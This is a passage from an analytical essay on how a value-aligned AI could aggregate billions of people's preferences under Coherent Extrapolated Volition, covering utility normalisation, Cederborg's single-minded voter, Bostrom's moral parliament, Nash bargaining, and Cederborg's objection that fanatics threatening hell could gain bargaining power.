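The choice between the two signs can also change which group wins. Suppose 40 people have an emotional strength of 4 and a settledness of 1, while the 60 on the other side have an emotional strength of 1 and a settledness of 3. The 40 win by 160 to 60 if votes are weighted by emotional strength, but the 60 win by 180 to 40 if they are weighted by settledness.

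Neither emotion nor settledness seems safe to use alone. If preferences are weighed by emotion, a Stoic who has spent decades learning not to get upset will lose to somebody who never tried. Weighing them by settledness favours people who have had the leisure to work out their philosophy, unless the extrapolation gives everybody the same chance to think. Even then, some people may end their reflection with several conflicting values, because they have noticed that several things matter.

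A fanatic's preferences can be both strong and consistent. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), the philosopher R. M. Hare imagined a Nazi so committed to his ideal that he would want the Nazis to kill him too if he turned out to be Jewish. The Nazi's philosophy is settled, and he applies it to himself without contradiction. Many real fanatics depend on false beliefs about history or about the people they hate, and more knowledge might cure them, but Hare's Nazi would still be a fanatic.

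Hare later replied, in *Moral Thinking* (1981), that a fanatic's preference would have to be implausibly strong to outweigh everything his victims stand to lose. That is convincing when the victims face death, since people want to stay alive about as clearly and strongly as they want anything, but it is less convincing for smaller impositions. Suppose 3% of humanity wants to abolish music, with a strength of 10 and no muddle. Another 40% would mildly miss it, with a strength of 1 and a muddle of 0.5, and the rest don't care. In the toy formula, the zealots score 0.30 and the music lovers 0.20. If opposition counts double, the music lovers score 0.40 and music is kept, but only until the zealots' strength passes about 13.

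The lottery method may make zealots' preferences look even stronger. Someone who cares about only one thing might accept almost any gamble with the rest of their life to get it, so that one thing takes up nearly the whole distance between their best and worst outcomes. A person who loves music, her children, her work and the sea has to fit all of them onto a single scale. If we gave everyone's scale the same length, her preference about music would measure as weaker than that of a zealot who cared only about music.

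## How can the strengths of different people's preferences be compared?

We decided to give the zealot and the music lover scales of the same length, but nothing in their choices requires this. We can stretch either scale without changing anything its owner would choose, so we need some standard beyond their behaviour to check a claim that her preference is ten times stronger than his.

Yet most of us make such comparisons all the time. A parent with two children and one window seat usually has a good idea which child minds more. Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord (2020) start from this puzzle in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. If a passionate 10% can counter a lukewarm 60%, we need an explanation of what makes the 10%'s preferences stronger.

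### Robbins's doubt

In 1938 the economist Lionel Robbins told a story about an official in India who tried to explain utilitarianism to a high-caste Brahmin. The Brahmin objected that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable nearby. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin, but couldn't see what observation would prove him wrong. Robbins was willing to treat people as equally capable of satisfaction, but he thought this was an ethical assumption rather than a scientific finding.

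*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) lists Robbins among the economists behind a broad consensus that any systematic way of comparing people must rely on outside value judgements. This is awkward for CEV, because Yudkowsky didn't want the programmers' own values to decide the outcome, and a rate of exchange between one person's preferences and another's looks very much like such a value.

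### What each kind of comparison allows

Amartya Sen showed in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) that there are several kinds of comparison between people, and that different rules need different kinds. Suppose apple juice has a utility of 7 for Anna and 3 for Ben, while orange has a utility of 4 for Anna and 5 for Ben. If we add up the utilities, apple wins by 10 to 9. If we choose whatever is best for the worst-off person, orange wins, because its lower utility is 4 and apple's is 3.

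If we add 100 to both of Ben's numbers, apple still has the higher total, by 110 to 109, but Anna is now the worst-off person under either juice, so the worst-off rule switches to apple. If we double Ben's original numbers instead, the totals become 13 for apple and 14 for orange, so adding them up favours orange. Adding therefore requires only a common *unit*, which lets us compare how much people gain or lose, while the worst-off rule requires a common *level*, which lets us compare how well off they are.

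| What we can compare between people | Relabelling that mustn't change the result | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and we have only rankings | Anything that keeps each person's order | Arrow's theorem applies |
| Nothing, but each person has a cardinal scale | Stretching and shifting each scale separately | Arrow's theorem still applies |
| Levels | The same order-preserving relabelling for everyone | Favouring the worst-off |
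| Units | Stretching all scales equally, shifting each separately | Adding up |
| Levels and units | Stretching and shifting all scales equally | Adding up, with extra weight for the worse-off if we like |

Peitler and Schlag (2024), citing Sen, point out in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* that individual cardinal scales aren't enough to escape Arrow's theorem. This point, in the second row, is easy to overlook because people sometimes suppose that the problem comes from using rankings and that cardinal utility removes it. The lottery method therefore can't help until we have some way to compare one person's scale with another's.

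Sen also thought that we don't always need an exact unit to compare people's gains and losses. We can say that the Romans lost more when Rome burned than Nero gained from enjoying it, without knowing precisely how to convert his units into theirs. Suppose Nero gained 1 on his own scale and a million Romans each lost 0.5 on theirs. His gain would outweigh their total loss only if one of his units were worth more than 500,000 of theirs, and hardly anyone would defend such a rate.

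With *partial comparability*, we can settle lopsided cases but not close ones, as the 60% and the 10% show. Suppose our best estimate is that the stargazers care five times as much as the majority about the moon, but we could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Their strength then lies between 2.5 and 10. In the toy formula with a half-muddled majority, they need a strength of 3 to match the majority, so we can't tell who wins. If opposition counts double, they need only 1.5, so they block the second moon at any strength in the range.

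### Being someone else

Harsanyi proposed that we imagine ourselves in other people's positions, with their tastes instead of our own. Someone who dislikes fish would then judge a fisherman's supper by the fisherman's tastes. Suppose you have an equal chance of being Anna or Ben, with all of that person's likes and dislikes, and you have to choose the juice before you know which. If you pick orange, you are judging that Ben would lose more from apple than Anna would gain. Economists use the term *extended preferences* for preferences between being one person in one situation and being another person in another.

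If everyone had the same extended preferences, those preferences would provide a single scale for the whole population. Harsanyi's approach assumes that they do, which *Fair Utilitarianism* describes as a key and much disputed assumption. Harsanyi reasoned that tastes have causes, such as biology and upbringing, so people who fully understood those causes ought to agree about what it is like to have those tastes.

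I doubt this follows. Two people could know exactly why a monk loves silence and why a racing driver loves speed, and still disagree about which life they would rather have. If they judge by their own values, the result isn't neutral between the monk and the driver, but it's hard to see what they would judge with if they set all their values aside. An AI could imagine both lives much more accurately than we can, but it would still need somebody's extended preferences to work from.

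One response is to accept that people will disagree and average their answers. Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, observes that we already compare people implicitly, for instance when we give money to one charity and not another. He takes the weight each person puts on Anna's well-being relative to Ben's and combines these ratios using a geometric mean. Suppose Anna counts a benefit to herself four times as heavily as one to Ben, Lucy counts the two equally, and Ben counts a benefit to himself twice as heavily as one to Anna. The ratios of Anna's weight to Ben's are 4, 1 and 0.5, so the group's ratio is

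(4 × 1 × 0.5)^(1/3) ≈ 1.26

An ordinary average of the ratios would be incoherent here. Averaging the ratios of Anna's weight to Ben's gives about 1.83, but averaging the inverse ratios gives about 1.08, so each person would count for more than the other.

Anna comes out ahead only because she is more selfish than Ben. In a population of billions, one person's ratio would barely move the average, but a shared prejudice would move it a great deal. If 90% of people count a benefit to a minority as worth a tenth of the same benefit to anyone else, and the other 10% count them equally, the group's weight for the minority is 0.1 raised to the power 0.9, or about 0.13. Members of the minority would then have to care nearly eight times as much as other people for their preferences to count equally. Extrapolation might remove the prejudice, but if it doesn't, Mori's method builds it into the unit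 of measurement.

Mori also requires society to defer to each person on matters that affect only that person. From this and some standard assumptions, he derives that people's concern for one another can affect only the weights. The wishes of Yudkowsky's animal-rights activists would therefore not count directly.

### Choosing a measuring stick

Caradonna and Raines ask whether some change that we can describe without mentioning anyone's preferences can serve as a unit for measuring everybody's. Extra money is the obvious candidate. If it is worth the same to people however much they already have, we can measure the strength of each person's other preferences by how much money they would give up to satisfy them. A small shift in the odds of a lottery can also serve as the unit, since the unit needn't be a physical good.

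Given such a unit, Caradonna and Raines prove that a planner who uses only the comparisons it supports, and otherwise meets versions of Arrow's conditions, must add up the utilities. But several units may be possible, and they can lead to different decisions. Suppose a town will receive nothing, a $10 million grant or a $100 million grant. On scales from 0 to 1, Anna puts $10 million at 0.5 and Ben puts it at 0.1. The town can choose between $10 million for certain and a 25% chance of $100 million.

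| Unit | Total for the certain grant | Total for the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Getting $100 million instead of nothing | 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 |
| Getting $10 million instead of nothing | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.5 + 2.5 = 3 |

Taking $100 million as the unit favours the certain grant, while taking $10 million favours the gamble. Both units are valid, and Anna's and Ben's preferences are the same in either case. Caradonna and Raines show that several famous rules, including Harsanyi's weighted sum, differ in their choice of unit. They accept that choosing between units may require further economic or moral considerations, and they don't claim that their numbers measure how strongly anyone feels.

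A common unit may also not exist. If no possible change would please everybody, nothing can serve as the unit. For all of humanity, the best candidate may be avoiding death. We could ask each person what risk of dying they would accept to get a second moon, or to prevent one. But a frail old man who is ready to die would accept large risks for almost anything, so he would appear to have strong preferences about almost everything. Economists have tried other units. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) describes a proposal by Fleurbaey and Zuber that makes a little extra consumption worth the same to everyone at the poverty line. That seems fairer to people in need, though it is a moral choice.

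### Equal range

*Normalisation* means rescaling everybody's utilities by a common rule so that we can add them. The simplest rule sets each person's worst option at 0 and best at 1:

rescaled utility of *x* = (*u*(*x*) − lowest *u*) / (highest *u* − lowest *u*)

Adding up the results is called *relative utilitarianism*. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) proved that it is the only rule that satisfies weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. They mainly gave up Arrow's requirement that the group's choice between two options ignore how strongly people feel. They argued that we can tell how strongly someone prefers one option to another only by considering further options, so a rule that counts strength must take those further options into account.

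Relative utilitarianism assumes that getting your best option instead of your worst is worth the same for everyone. Karni and Weymark derive it by adding an impartiality condition to Harsanyi's: if two people have opposed preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent, the group should be indifferent too. The condition leads to relative utilitarianism only if "equal strength" means equal fractions of each person's range. Somebody like Robbins's Brahmin would deny that it means this, though the condition is otherwise hard to object to.

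The result also depends on which options are on the list. Peitler and Schlag give an example in which five children face options x and y. Under x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of a painful illness. Under y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If x and y are the only options, each child scores their favourite 1 and the other 0, so x wins by 4 to 1.

If the list also includes, for each of the four healthy children, an outcome in which that child dies instead, losing one toy becomes a tiny part of that child's range, and y might be at 0.999. The totals become about 5 for y and 4 for x, so the sick child lives.

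With only two options on the list, equal range is the same as majority rule. Everyone who isn't indifferent has a gap of exactly 1, however much or little they care. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show that the same is true of any normalisation of this statistical kind. They also show that if we redo the scaling for each new choice, we get cycles like the one among Maya, Tom and Lucy. A programmer who wanted strength of preference to count could still exclude it by listing only two options.

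A long list avoids this, but then options nobody would choose can decide the result. Suppose Anna puts apple juice at 1, orange at 0.6 and water at 0, while Ben puts orange at 1, apple at 0.5 and water at 0. Orange wins by 1.6 to 1.5. Now somebody adds ditch water. Anna thinks it is no worse than ordinary water, but Ben finds it as far below water as water is below orange. On his new scale, ditch water is at 0, water at 0.5, apple at 0.75 and orange at 1. Apple now wins by 1.75 to 1.6, although neither has changed their mind about apple or orange.

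Arrow noticed in 1951 that the 0-to-1 scale is sensitive to inferior options in this way, according to *Quantifying Inefficiency*. Peitler and Schlag show that, under their other conditions, we must accept one of two problems. If we scale over the options actually available, removing one may change how the others compare. If we scale over everything possible, people's feelings about unavailable options matter.

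I think this is a bigger problem for a powerful AI than for an ordinary committee, because a superintelligence could cause torments and delights beyond anything we know. If we scale each person's preferences across all these possible outcomes, someone who especially dreads one torment will have a very wide range, so their everyday preferences will count for less. They could lose a disagreement about zoos, for example, because they so strongly dread an outcome that nobody wants.

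### Equal variance

Sen doubted that the 0-to-1 scale was fairer than the alternatives. We could just as well set each person's worst option at 0 and make that person's utilities for all the options add up to 1. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that some scales are less fair than others. Suppose there are ten options. Rosa dreads one and likes the other nine equally, while Jim longs for one and is indifferent among the rest. Their preferences are mirror images, so Rosa and Jim should presumably have equal influence. Under Sen's alternative, each of Rosa's nine good options gets 1/9 and Jim's favourite gets 1, so his preference counts nine times as heavily as hers.

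Equal range treats Rosa and Jim alike, but it favours any person or moral theory that sorts almost everything into two groups. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues illustrate this with a person who is unsure which moral theory is right, which is the case they mostly discuss, although they apply the same mathematics to groups of people. Sophie is 99% confident in a utilitarian theory whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and gives 1% to a theory that forbids all lying. A murderer is at her door, and she could save her family by lying. Equal range makes the lie as bad on the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one, so she has to let the murderer in.

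They prefer to look at how a person's utilities spread out over all the options. *Variance* is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation, σ. If *m* is a person's mean utility over *n* equally weighted options, then

σ² = [(*u*₁ − *m*)² + … + (*u*ₙ − *m*)²] / *n*

rescaled utility of *x* = (*u*(*x*) − *m*) / σ

One argument for this starts from the fact that someone who is indifferent among all the options has no influence on the result. We might measure a person's influence by how far their utilities are from complete indifference, and give everyone the same distance. With the ordinary geometric notion of distance, this means giving everyone's utilities the same variance. With other notions, it can mean giving them the same range or the same average distance from the median.

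Another argument for equal variance draws on the study of voting power. Suppose we give slightly more weight to one person's utilities, without knowing anything about what the others want. If everyone's utilities have been rescaled to have equal variance, the expected benefit of the extra weight, measured on the rescaled utilities, is the same whoever receives it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively conclude that equal variance best captures the idea of an "equal say".

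However, giving people an equal say may not be the same as comparing their preferences correctly. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open whether normalisation measures how strengths of preference really compare, deliberately overrides the real comparison for fairness, or supplies a comparison where there is no fact of the matter. If its purpose is fairness, it resembles giving everyone the same number of votes to allocate. That may be an excellent thing to do, but it doesn't show that the stargazers care more about the sky than the majority does.

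### The single-minded voter

In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg argues that equal variance would be disastrous for an AI serving billions of people. He imagines Bob, who cares about exactly one outcome and regards everything else as equally bad. Put Bob's favourite at 1 and the other *n* − 1 options at 0. His mean is 1/*n*, and his variance is

σ² = (1/*n*)(1 − 1/*n*) = (*n* − 1)/*n*²

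When we divide by σ, the gap between Bob's favourite and anything else becomes

1/σ = *n* / √(*n* − 1)

which is about √*n* once *n* is large. Compare a neighbour who finds half the options best and the other half worst. Her mean is 1/2 and her standard deviation is 1/2, so the gap between her good and bad options is always 2.

With 26 options, Bob's gap is 26/5, or 5.2. If two such neighbours put his favourite in their bad half and some alternative in their good half, they lose 4 in total when his favourite is chosen over that alternative, so Bob wins by 5.2 to 4. Under equal range, everyone's gap is 1, and he loses by 2 to 1.

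| Number of options | Bob's gap | Neighbours he can outvote |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 5.2 | 2 |
| 101 | 10.1 | 5 |
| 10,001 | 100.01 | 50 |
| 1,000,001 | 1,000.001 | 500 |
| about 2.6 × 10²⁰ | about 16 billion | about 8 billion |

Bob can outvote any number of neighbours if there are enough options. He needs roughly 4*k*² options to outvote *k* neighbours, and an AI could easily have that many. If it can vary just 68 yes-or-no details of the world independently, there are nearly 3 × 10²⁰ possible outcomes, enough for Bob to outvote everyone alive. He would win even if everyone else thought his favourite was the worst possible outcome. Cederborg adds that related methods have the same problem. They can even be worse. For example, if we equalise the average distance from the median, Bob's gap with 26 options is 26.

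Bob's power comes entirely from the length of the list, so an obvious objection is that we've counted the options badly. Suppose 25 of the 26 options are second moons of slightly different colours, and Bob's favourite is having no second moon. If we count all the moons as one option, *n* falls to 2, Bob's gap falls to 2, and he has no more influence than anyone else. *Cloning indifference*, a property that *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* uses to test normalisations, is meant to rule out such effects. Equal variance fails such a test, but equal range passes because copying an option doesn't change anybody's best or worst.

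Cederborg's answer is that Bob wins however we count. Any ordinary person has a huge number of nearly best outcomes and a huge number of nearly worst ones, since small changes to a good world usually leave it good, while Bob has only one outcome he wants. This seems right if every outcome gets roughly equal weight. But Cotton-Barratt and colleagues allow the weights to differ, and suggest using how probable each option seems before any evidence comes in. If Bob's favourite has a share *p* of the total weight, his gap is

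1 / √(*p*(1 − *p*))

So we could limit him by giving his favourite a larger share. If each of eight billion people had a different favourite, and the weight were divided equally among those favourites, Bob's share would be one in eight billion. His gap would then be about 89,000, enough to outvote some 45,000 of his neighbours but no longer all of humanity. So I think Cederborg is overstating it when he says the counting makes no difference, though Bob would still have far more than an equal say. Whoever set the weights would also have a good deal of power over everyone.

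Capping Bob's gap or returning to equal range would stop him, but would again favour people who sort everything into two piles. Extrapolation might also soften Bob's single-mindedness, but in a population of eight billion it would have to succeed with everybody like him. His preference is clear and consistent, so CEV's discount for muddle wouldn't reduce its weight.

### Would reading minds settle it?

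Economists have had to rely on people's choices as evidence of their preferences because they couldn't observe people's minds directly. Yudkowsky's AI is supposed to understand people in far more detail, so perhaps it could measure how much each person cares. Coakley (2015), in *Interpersonal comparisons of the good*, describes comparison as an "epistemic" problem, "not impossible". If Coakley is right, better access to minds ought to make comparison easier.

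This has some merit. If Anna had an exact duplicate, with the same brain in the same state, looking at the same glass of juice, it would be very strange to insist that the duplicate might want the juice ten times as much. If that's right, facts about minds constrain comparisons, and Robbins's doubt goes too far if it means that anything is possible. The Brahmin and the untouchable aren't duplicates, but they are both human, and a thorough study of their brains might find nothing to support a tenfold difference.

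People differ in several ways at once, and we'd have to decide which differences count. Suppose the AI finds that going without music causes Rosa intense distress, measuring 8 on its instruments, for one hour. It causes Jim mild distress, measuring 2, for ten hours. Rosa's distress has the higher peak, while Jim's adds up to more, 20 against 8. Rosa would give up a night's sleep to hear a concert and Jim wouldn't, but Jim has thought about music for years and is sure it's one of the most important things in life. Even if the AI knew all of this exactly, it would still need to be told whether strength means the peak, the total, the sacrifice or the conviction.

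We face the same sort of question when we ask which of two cities is bigger. Even a perfect map won't help until we say whether we mean area or population. With cities we can report both, but an AI that has to choose between Rosa and Jim needs a single answer.

CEV has the additional problem that it must compare the preferences of people who don't exist. The AI can examine Fred's brain as it is today, but the Fred who has had years of education and reflection is only a prediction. To read the strength of that Fred's feelings from his brain, the AI would have to model the brain closely, and Yudkowsky hoped to avoid such detailed simulations in case they were persons. The AI might learn from a rougher forecast which side Fred would take, but not how strongly he would feel.

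If we let the extrapolated people choose the standard, much as Yudkowsky lets them choose a replacement for the initial dynamic, we would still need a way to combine their answers. Suppose the only one of the 26 outcomes Bob finds acceptable is a world governed by equal variance, while his two neighbours want a world governed by equal range. Bob wins if we begin with equal variance, and his neighbours win if we begin with equal range. Either way the starting rule stays, so the programmers' first choice would decide which rule humanity ended up with.

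## Can bargaining replace adding up?

Two people can strike a bargain without measuring their preferences on a common scale to see who cares more. If Anna lets Ben choose the hedge between their gardens and Ben lets Anna choose the gate, each gives up something minor for something they wanted more. Yudkowsky uses this idea in his later account of CEV to explain how a small group with a strong preference could prevail. But every bargain depends on what happens if the parties fail to agree, and choosing that fallback is as hard as choosing a common scale.

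### A parliament of delegates

The idea comes from work on a different problem, how a person should act when they don't know which moral theory is right. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, imagined that each theory sends delegates to a parliament, in proportion to how probable the person thinks it is. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. Someone who gives utilitarianism 10% and egoism 90% would live mostly for himself, but might donate part of his income to reducing risks to humanity's survival, because the utilitarian delegates would give way on nearly everything else to get this.

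Under ordinary voting, the egoists would win every vote and have no reason to trade. So Bostrom has the delegates act as if a lottery will settle each vote, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. The egoists then fear a 10% chance of losing, which gives them a reason to make a deal. In fact the option with the most votes always wins, but the delegates don't know this.

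*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) sets out the model more formally. Delegates may trade votes across motions, propose new options, or agree to back a compromise. In the main example, Kira chooses between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry. Of her 100 delegates, 40 count only human welfare and want the pie, which she would enjoy most. Another 30 care about pigs but not clams, 10 care about both, and 20 think eating pork is always wrong. So 60 delegates strongly oppose the pie, 10 strongly oppose the clams, and nobody strongly opposes the curry. Each group fears that the lottery might pick the dish it can't accept, so Newberry and Ord expect the delegates to settle on the curry.

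The pretended lottery is harmless when the delegates exist only in Kira's imagination, but it is awkward for CEV. Yudkowsky's extrapolated people know everything the AI knows, which presumably includes how it counts votes, and a majority that knew it was certain to win would stop bargaining. The designers could appoint delegates who don't know the real rule, but then minorities' protection would depend on a false belief, which idealisation was meant to remove.

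### Spending influence on animals

On the parliamentary reading of CEV, everyone has the same limited amount of influence and can use more of it on the decisions they care about most. In a simple model of this, each person divides 100 points among the issues, and the side with more points on an issue wins it. Suppose 5 people in every 100 are animal-rights activists, who put 99 points into protecting animals and 1 into stopping a second moon. The other 95 put 1 point into being allowed to hunt and 99 into getting the second moon.

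| Issue | Activists' points | Everyone else's points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 5 × 99 = 495 | 95 × 1 = 95 | Animals are safe |
| Second moon | 5 × 1 = 5 | 95 × 99 = 9,405 | The AI makes the moon |

Yudkowsky hoped for this result, and the activists would keep winning until the others each put more than about 5.2 points into hunting.

The budget measures how much each person cares about animals relative to their other concerns. If the activists felt everything a hundred times more intensely than their neighbours, they would still have only 100 points each. Newberry and Ord count this as a strength of the parliament, because a moral theory can't gain influence by treating every decision as momentous. But this is a narrower meaning of "strong preference" than Yudkowsky's, which covered emotions and settled philosophy. Stargazers who are equally passionate about the sky and twenty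 other things would have few points to spend on the sky.

The activists may also complain that if animals have a right not to suffer, people who respect that right shouldn't have to protect it with influence they could have used for something else. Yudkowsky considers this complaint when he explains why CEV extrapolates only humans. He replies that other people may not think it just to build the activists' view into the AI from the start, and that programmers have no particular reason to listen to an activist rather than to somebody who disagrees. If a majority doesn't want to protect animals, he thinks it reasonable that those who do should "expend some negotiating strength". He wants to be fair to everyone and to avoid a fight over who gets to rule the world.

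This is a good answer to someone who wants to program their own morality into the AI, since everybody else could ask for the same. It is less convincing as an account of fairness, because the rule penalises people for caring about others. After spending points on their cause, the activists have 1 point each left for everything else, including how they will live, while people who care only about themselves keep all their points. The rule also penalises people for being disliked, because those whose neighbours would mildly enjoy hurting them have to spend influence on their own safety. They might not have enough, since Yudkowsky accepts that a large, selfish majority could outbid even a determined minority.

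### Nash's formula

The budget leaves out the deals themselves. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a formula for the deal that bargainers should reach, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, applied a version of it to moral theories. It works in the same way for people. The formula starts from the *disagreement point*, which is what each party would get without a deal. For each possible deal *x*, we take each party's gain over that point, raise it to the power of that party's share of the influence, and multiply the results:

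score of *x* = (*u*₁(*x*) − *d*₁)^(*p*₁) × (*u*₂(*x*) − *d*₂)^(*p*₂) × …

Here *u* is a party's utility from the deal, *d* is its utility at the disagreement point, and *p* is its share of the influence. The parties choose the highest-scoring deal, or lottery among deals, that leaves none of them worse off than at the disagreement point.

Suppose Anna and Ben have equal influence and will get nothing to drink, which is worth 0 to each, unless they agree. Apple juice is worth 1 to Anna and 0 to Ben, orange is worth 0 to Anna and 1 to Ben, and pineapple is worth 0.7 to each. Apple and orange both score 0, because one person gains nothing. Tossing a coin between them scores 0.5, and pineapple scores √(0.7 × 0.7), or 0.7, so they drink pineapple. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the same numbers to show that the compromise still wins if one side has between 30% and 70% of the influence.

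If we multiply all of Ben's utilities by ten and add them to Anna's, orange now beats pineapple by 10 to 7.7. In Nash's formula, the same change only multiplies every score by √10, so pineapple still wins, with about 2.2 against about 1.6 for the coin toss. Adding a constant to Ben's utilities changes nothing either, because it cancels out when we subtract his disagreement point. We therefore don't need to know how Ben's utility scale compares with Anna's.

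The drawback is that bargaining can ignore strength of preference when there is only one issue. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that if two parties disagree about two options, and the disagreement point gives each party its worst result, the formula picks a lottery in proportion to their influence. If 60% mildly want a second moon and 10% passionately oppose it, the chance of a second moon would be 6/7, or about 86%, however strongly the opponents felt. Strength matters only when we bundle the moon with other issues, so that the opponents can offer something in exchange.

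The outcome therefore depends on how we divide up the decisions. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example, Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to local homeless people or to preventing human extinction. She is evenly split between a utilitarian theory, on which the choice about money matters most, and a common-sense theory, on which the choice about killing matters most. If she takes the decisions separately, the formula has her toss a coin for each. If she takes them together, she follows each theory on the decision that matters most under it. Newberry and Ord's proposal has the same difficulty. Separate votes can lead to a series of decisions that every delegate would have swapped for another, but a single vote on everything is far too complicated for a person to work out, though an AI might manage it.

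Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also object to how the formula treats risk. James wants to divide a donation between fighting poverty and helping animals. If each theory values every extra dollar equally, the formula scores splitting the money and tossing a weighted coin to decide which cause gets all of it equally. Most people who like to split their donations wouldn't accept the coin toss. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one version of adding up, in which each theory's utilities are first normalised.

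### What if they don't agree?

In ordinary bargaining, the disagreement point is a fact about the world. If a buyer and a seller can't agree on a price, the seller keeps the car. An AI's delegates have no such default, so somebody has to choose a disagreement point for them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list several candidates, including everyone's worst outcome, some fixed option such as doing nothing, and the *random-dictator baseline*, in which a party drawn by lot decides everything. Bostrom's pretended lottery amounts to the last of these, because delegates who fail to make a deal each vote for their own favourite. Newberry and Ord avoid the name "random dictator" for the procedure as a whole, because it is meant to get the delegates to compromise before anyone draws a vote.

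The choice of disagreement point can decide whether the activists succeed. Suppose each person's utilities are their points from the budget, so that having both animals safe and a second moon is worth 99 to everyone. If the disagreement point is everyone's worst outcome, worth 0 to each side, then this is the outcome under Nash's formula.

Under a random-dictator baseline, the activists expect 5% of 100, or 5, and the others expect 95% of 100, or 95. Protecting animals would still benefit both sides, but the others would gain only 4 by agreeing, so they can drive a hard bargain. If everyone gets the moon and animals are safe with probability *t*, the activists gain 99*t* − 5 and the others gain 5 − *t*. The score is

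(99*t* − 5)^0.05 × (5 − *t*)^0.95

which is highest when *t* is about 0.3. So the animals get a 30% chance of safety. The activists have a weak hand because even an activist with total power would do nothing worse to the others than ban hunting and cancel the moon.

### Bargaining with people who hate you

Thomas Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023) describes a hypothetical case in which some people would do much worse. A few fanatics believe, sincerely and not as a bargaining tactic, that everyone else is a heretic who deserves to suffer as much as possible. Because the delegates act as if a lottery will decide the outcome, the heretics' delegates have to treat even a few votes for maximum punishment as a real danger, and they will make concessions to avoid it.

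Yudkowsky puts numbers on this. Suppose 1% of people would create a hell for everyone else, and this hell is 100 times as bad as the best future is good. Put the best future at 1, nothing at all at 0, and hell at −100. Without a deal, everyone else expects

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

The other 99% would be better off with nothing, so they would give up almost the whole future for a deal. If the 1% merely wanted to keep everything for themselves, the others would expect 0.99 and would never concede more than a hundredth of the future. In general, a group with share *p* can push everyone else's expected value below zero if its hell is more than (1 − *p*)/*p* times as bad as the best future is good. This threshold is 9 times for a tenth of the population and 999 times for a thousandth.

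Although the other 99% of people are willing to give up nearly everything, how much they have to give up depends on what else the fanatics want. Suppose having the whole future to themselves, with nobody suffering, would be half as good for the fanatics as hell. Nash's formula then gives them only about 3% of the future, because the other 99% of people have 99% of the influence. But if it would be only 1.25% as good as hell, they get about 80%, because they would rather take their 1% chance of hell than accept much less. So Yudkowsky is right that 1% could "steal the entire future", or most of it, but only if they want little apart from other people's suffering.

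Cederborg's fanatics are of this kind, and the only compromise they will accept is a lesser punishment. In his example, the AI creates 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic, designs them so that the heretic will care deeply about them, and torments them for 10¹⁵ years. The heretics agree because a powerful AI could think of something far worse. On a utility scale that extends down to the worst outcome, this torment ranks almost as high for them as their favourite future. In another version, heretics who are willing to convert protect themselves by voting to punish those who aren't.

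A later reviewer of the post suggested a smaller example, with five people, one of them a sadist who likes spanking, and some cake. If a fair share of cake is worth 1 and a spanking is worth −9, then with a 0.8 chance of the cake and a 0.2 chance of a spanking, each of the other four expects 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−9) = −1, so they would rather let the sadist have all the cake.

Bostrom's parliament rarely has this problem when it is used for moral uncertainty. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* explains that it would be surprising if one of the moral theories a person finds plausible called for torturing the others, but that among billions of people, some are bound to want to torture others.

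Bargaining can reward cruelty, which makes even the favourable case look worse. In the comments on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg describes two animal-rights activists who sound identical in conversation. Todd opposes all suffering. Jeff wants other people to be morally pure, and when he learns that they would go on eating meat even after full reflection, he wants them punished. Jeff has far more bargaining power than Todd. In our example, suppose an activist drawn by lot would punish everyone else badly enough to put them at −300, and would enjoy this no more than stopping the moon. This added cruelty lowers the others' expectation without a deal from 95 to 80, so Nash's formula now makes the animals completely safe instead of giving them a 30% chance.

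In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts the objection and calls it more than sufficient reason not to start from a random-dictator baseline. He adds that anyone who can't reliably spot such a problem, potentially including himself, isn't smart enough to implement CEV.

### Replies in the comments

One reply to Cederborg is that the case resembles *Pascal's mugging*, a puzzle in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss controls a decision, and that there should be a limit to how bad an outcome can be for anyone. If nothing can be worse than −10, the lesser punishment might be −9, and nobody would accept a certain −9 to avoid a 1% chance of −10. Cederborg answers that one in a hundred isn't a tiny chance. He also expects a large gap between the two punishments, because the lesser one includes only torments that a heretic could comprehend, while a superintelligence would use all its ingenuity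 to design the greater one.

A limit reduces the advantage of hatred but doesn't remove it. With a floor of −10, the others expect 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−10), or 0.89, so they would still give up as much as 11% of the future to a group that is 1% of the population. Cederborg gives a milder case in which Steve wants everyone else punished but will accept extra resources instead, and the more hateful he is, the more he gets. The commenter who proposed the limit agrees that nobody should gain by trying to harm others, and suspects the design is wrong.

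The comments also propose letting people delete all knowledge of themselves from others' minds, and forbidding any outcome that includes someone who doesn't consent to be there. Cederborg replies that the fanatics think an AI that lets heretics go unpunished is wicked, and forgetting particular heretics wouldn't change this. His reply seems right about deletion. The consent rule looks stronger, since a tormented person would presumably refuse to be there, but it comes close to giving everybody a veto.

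### Changing the baseline

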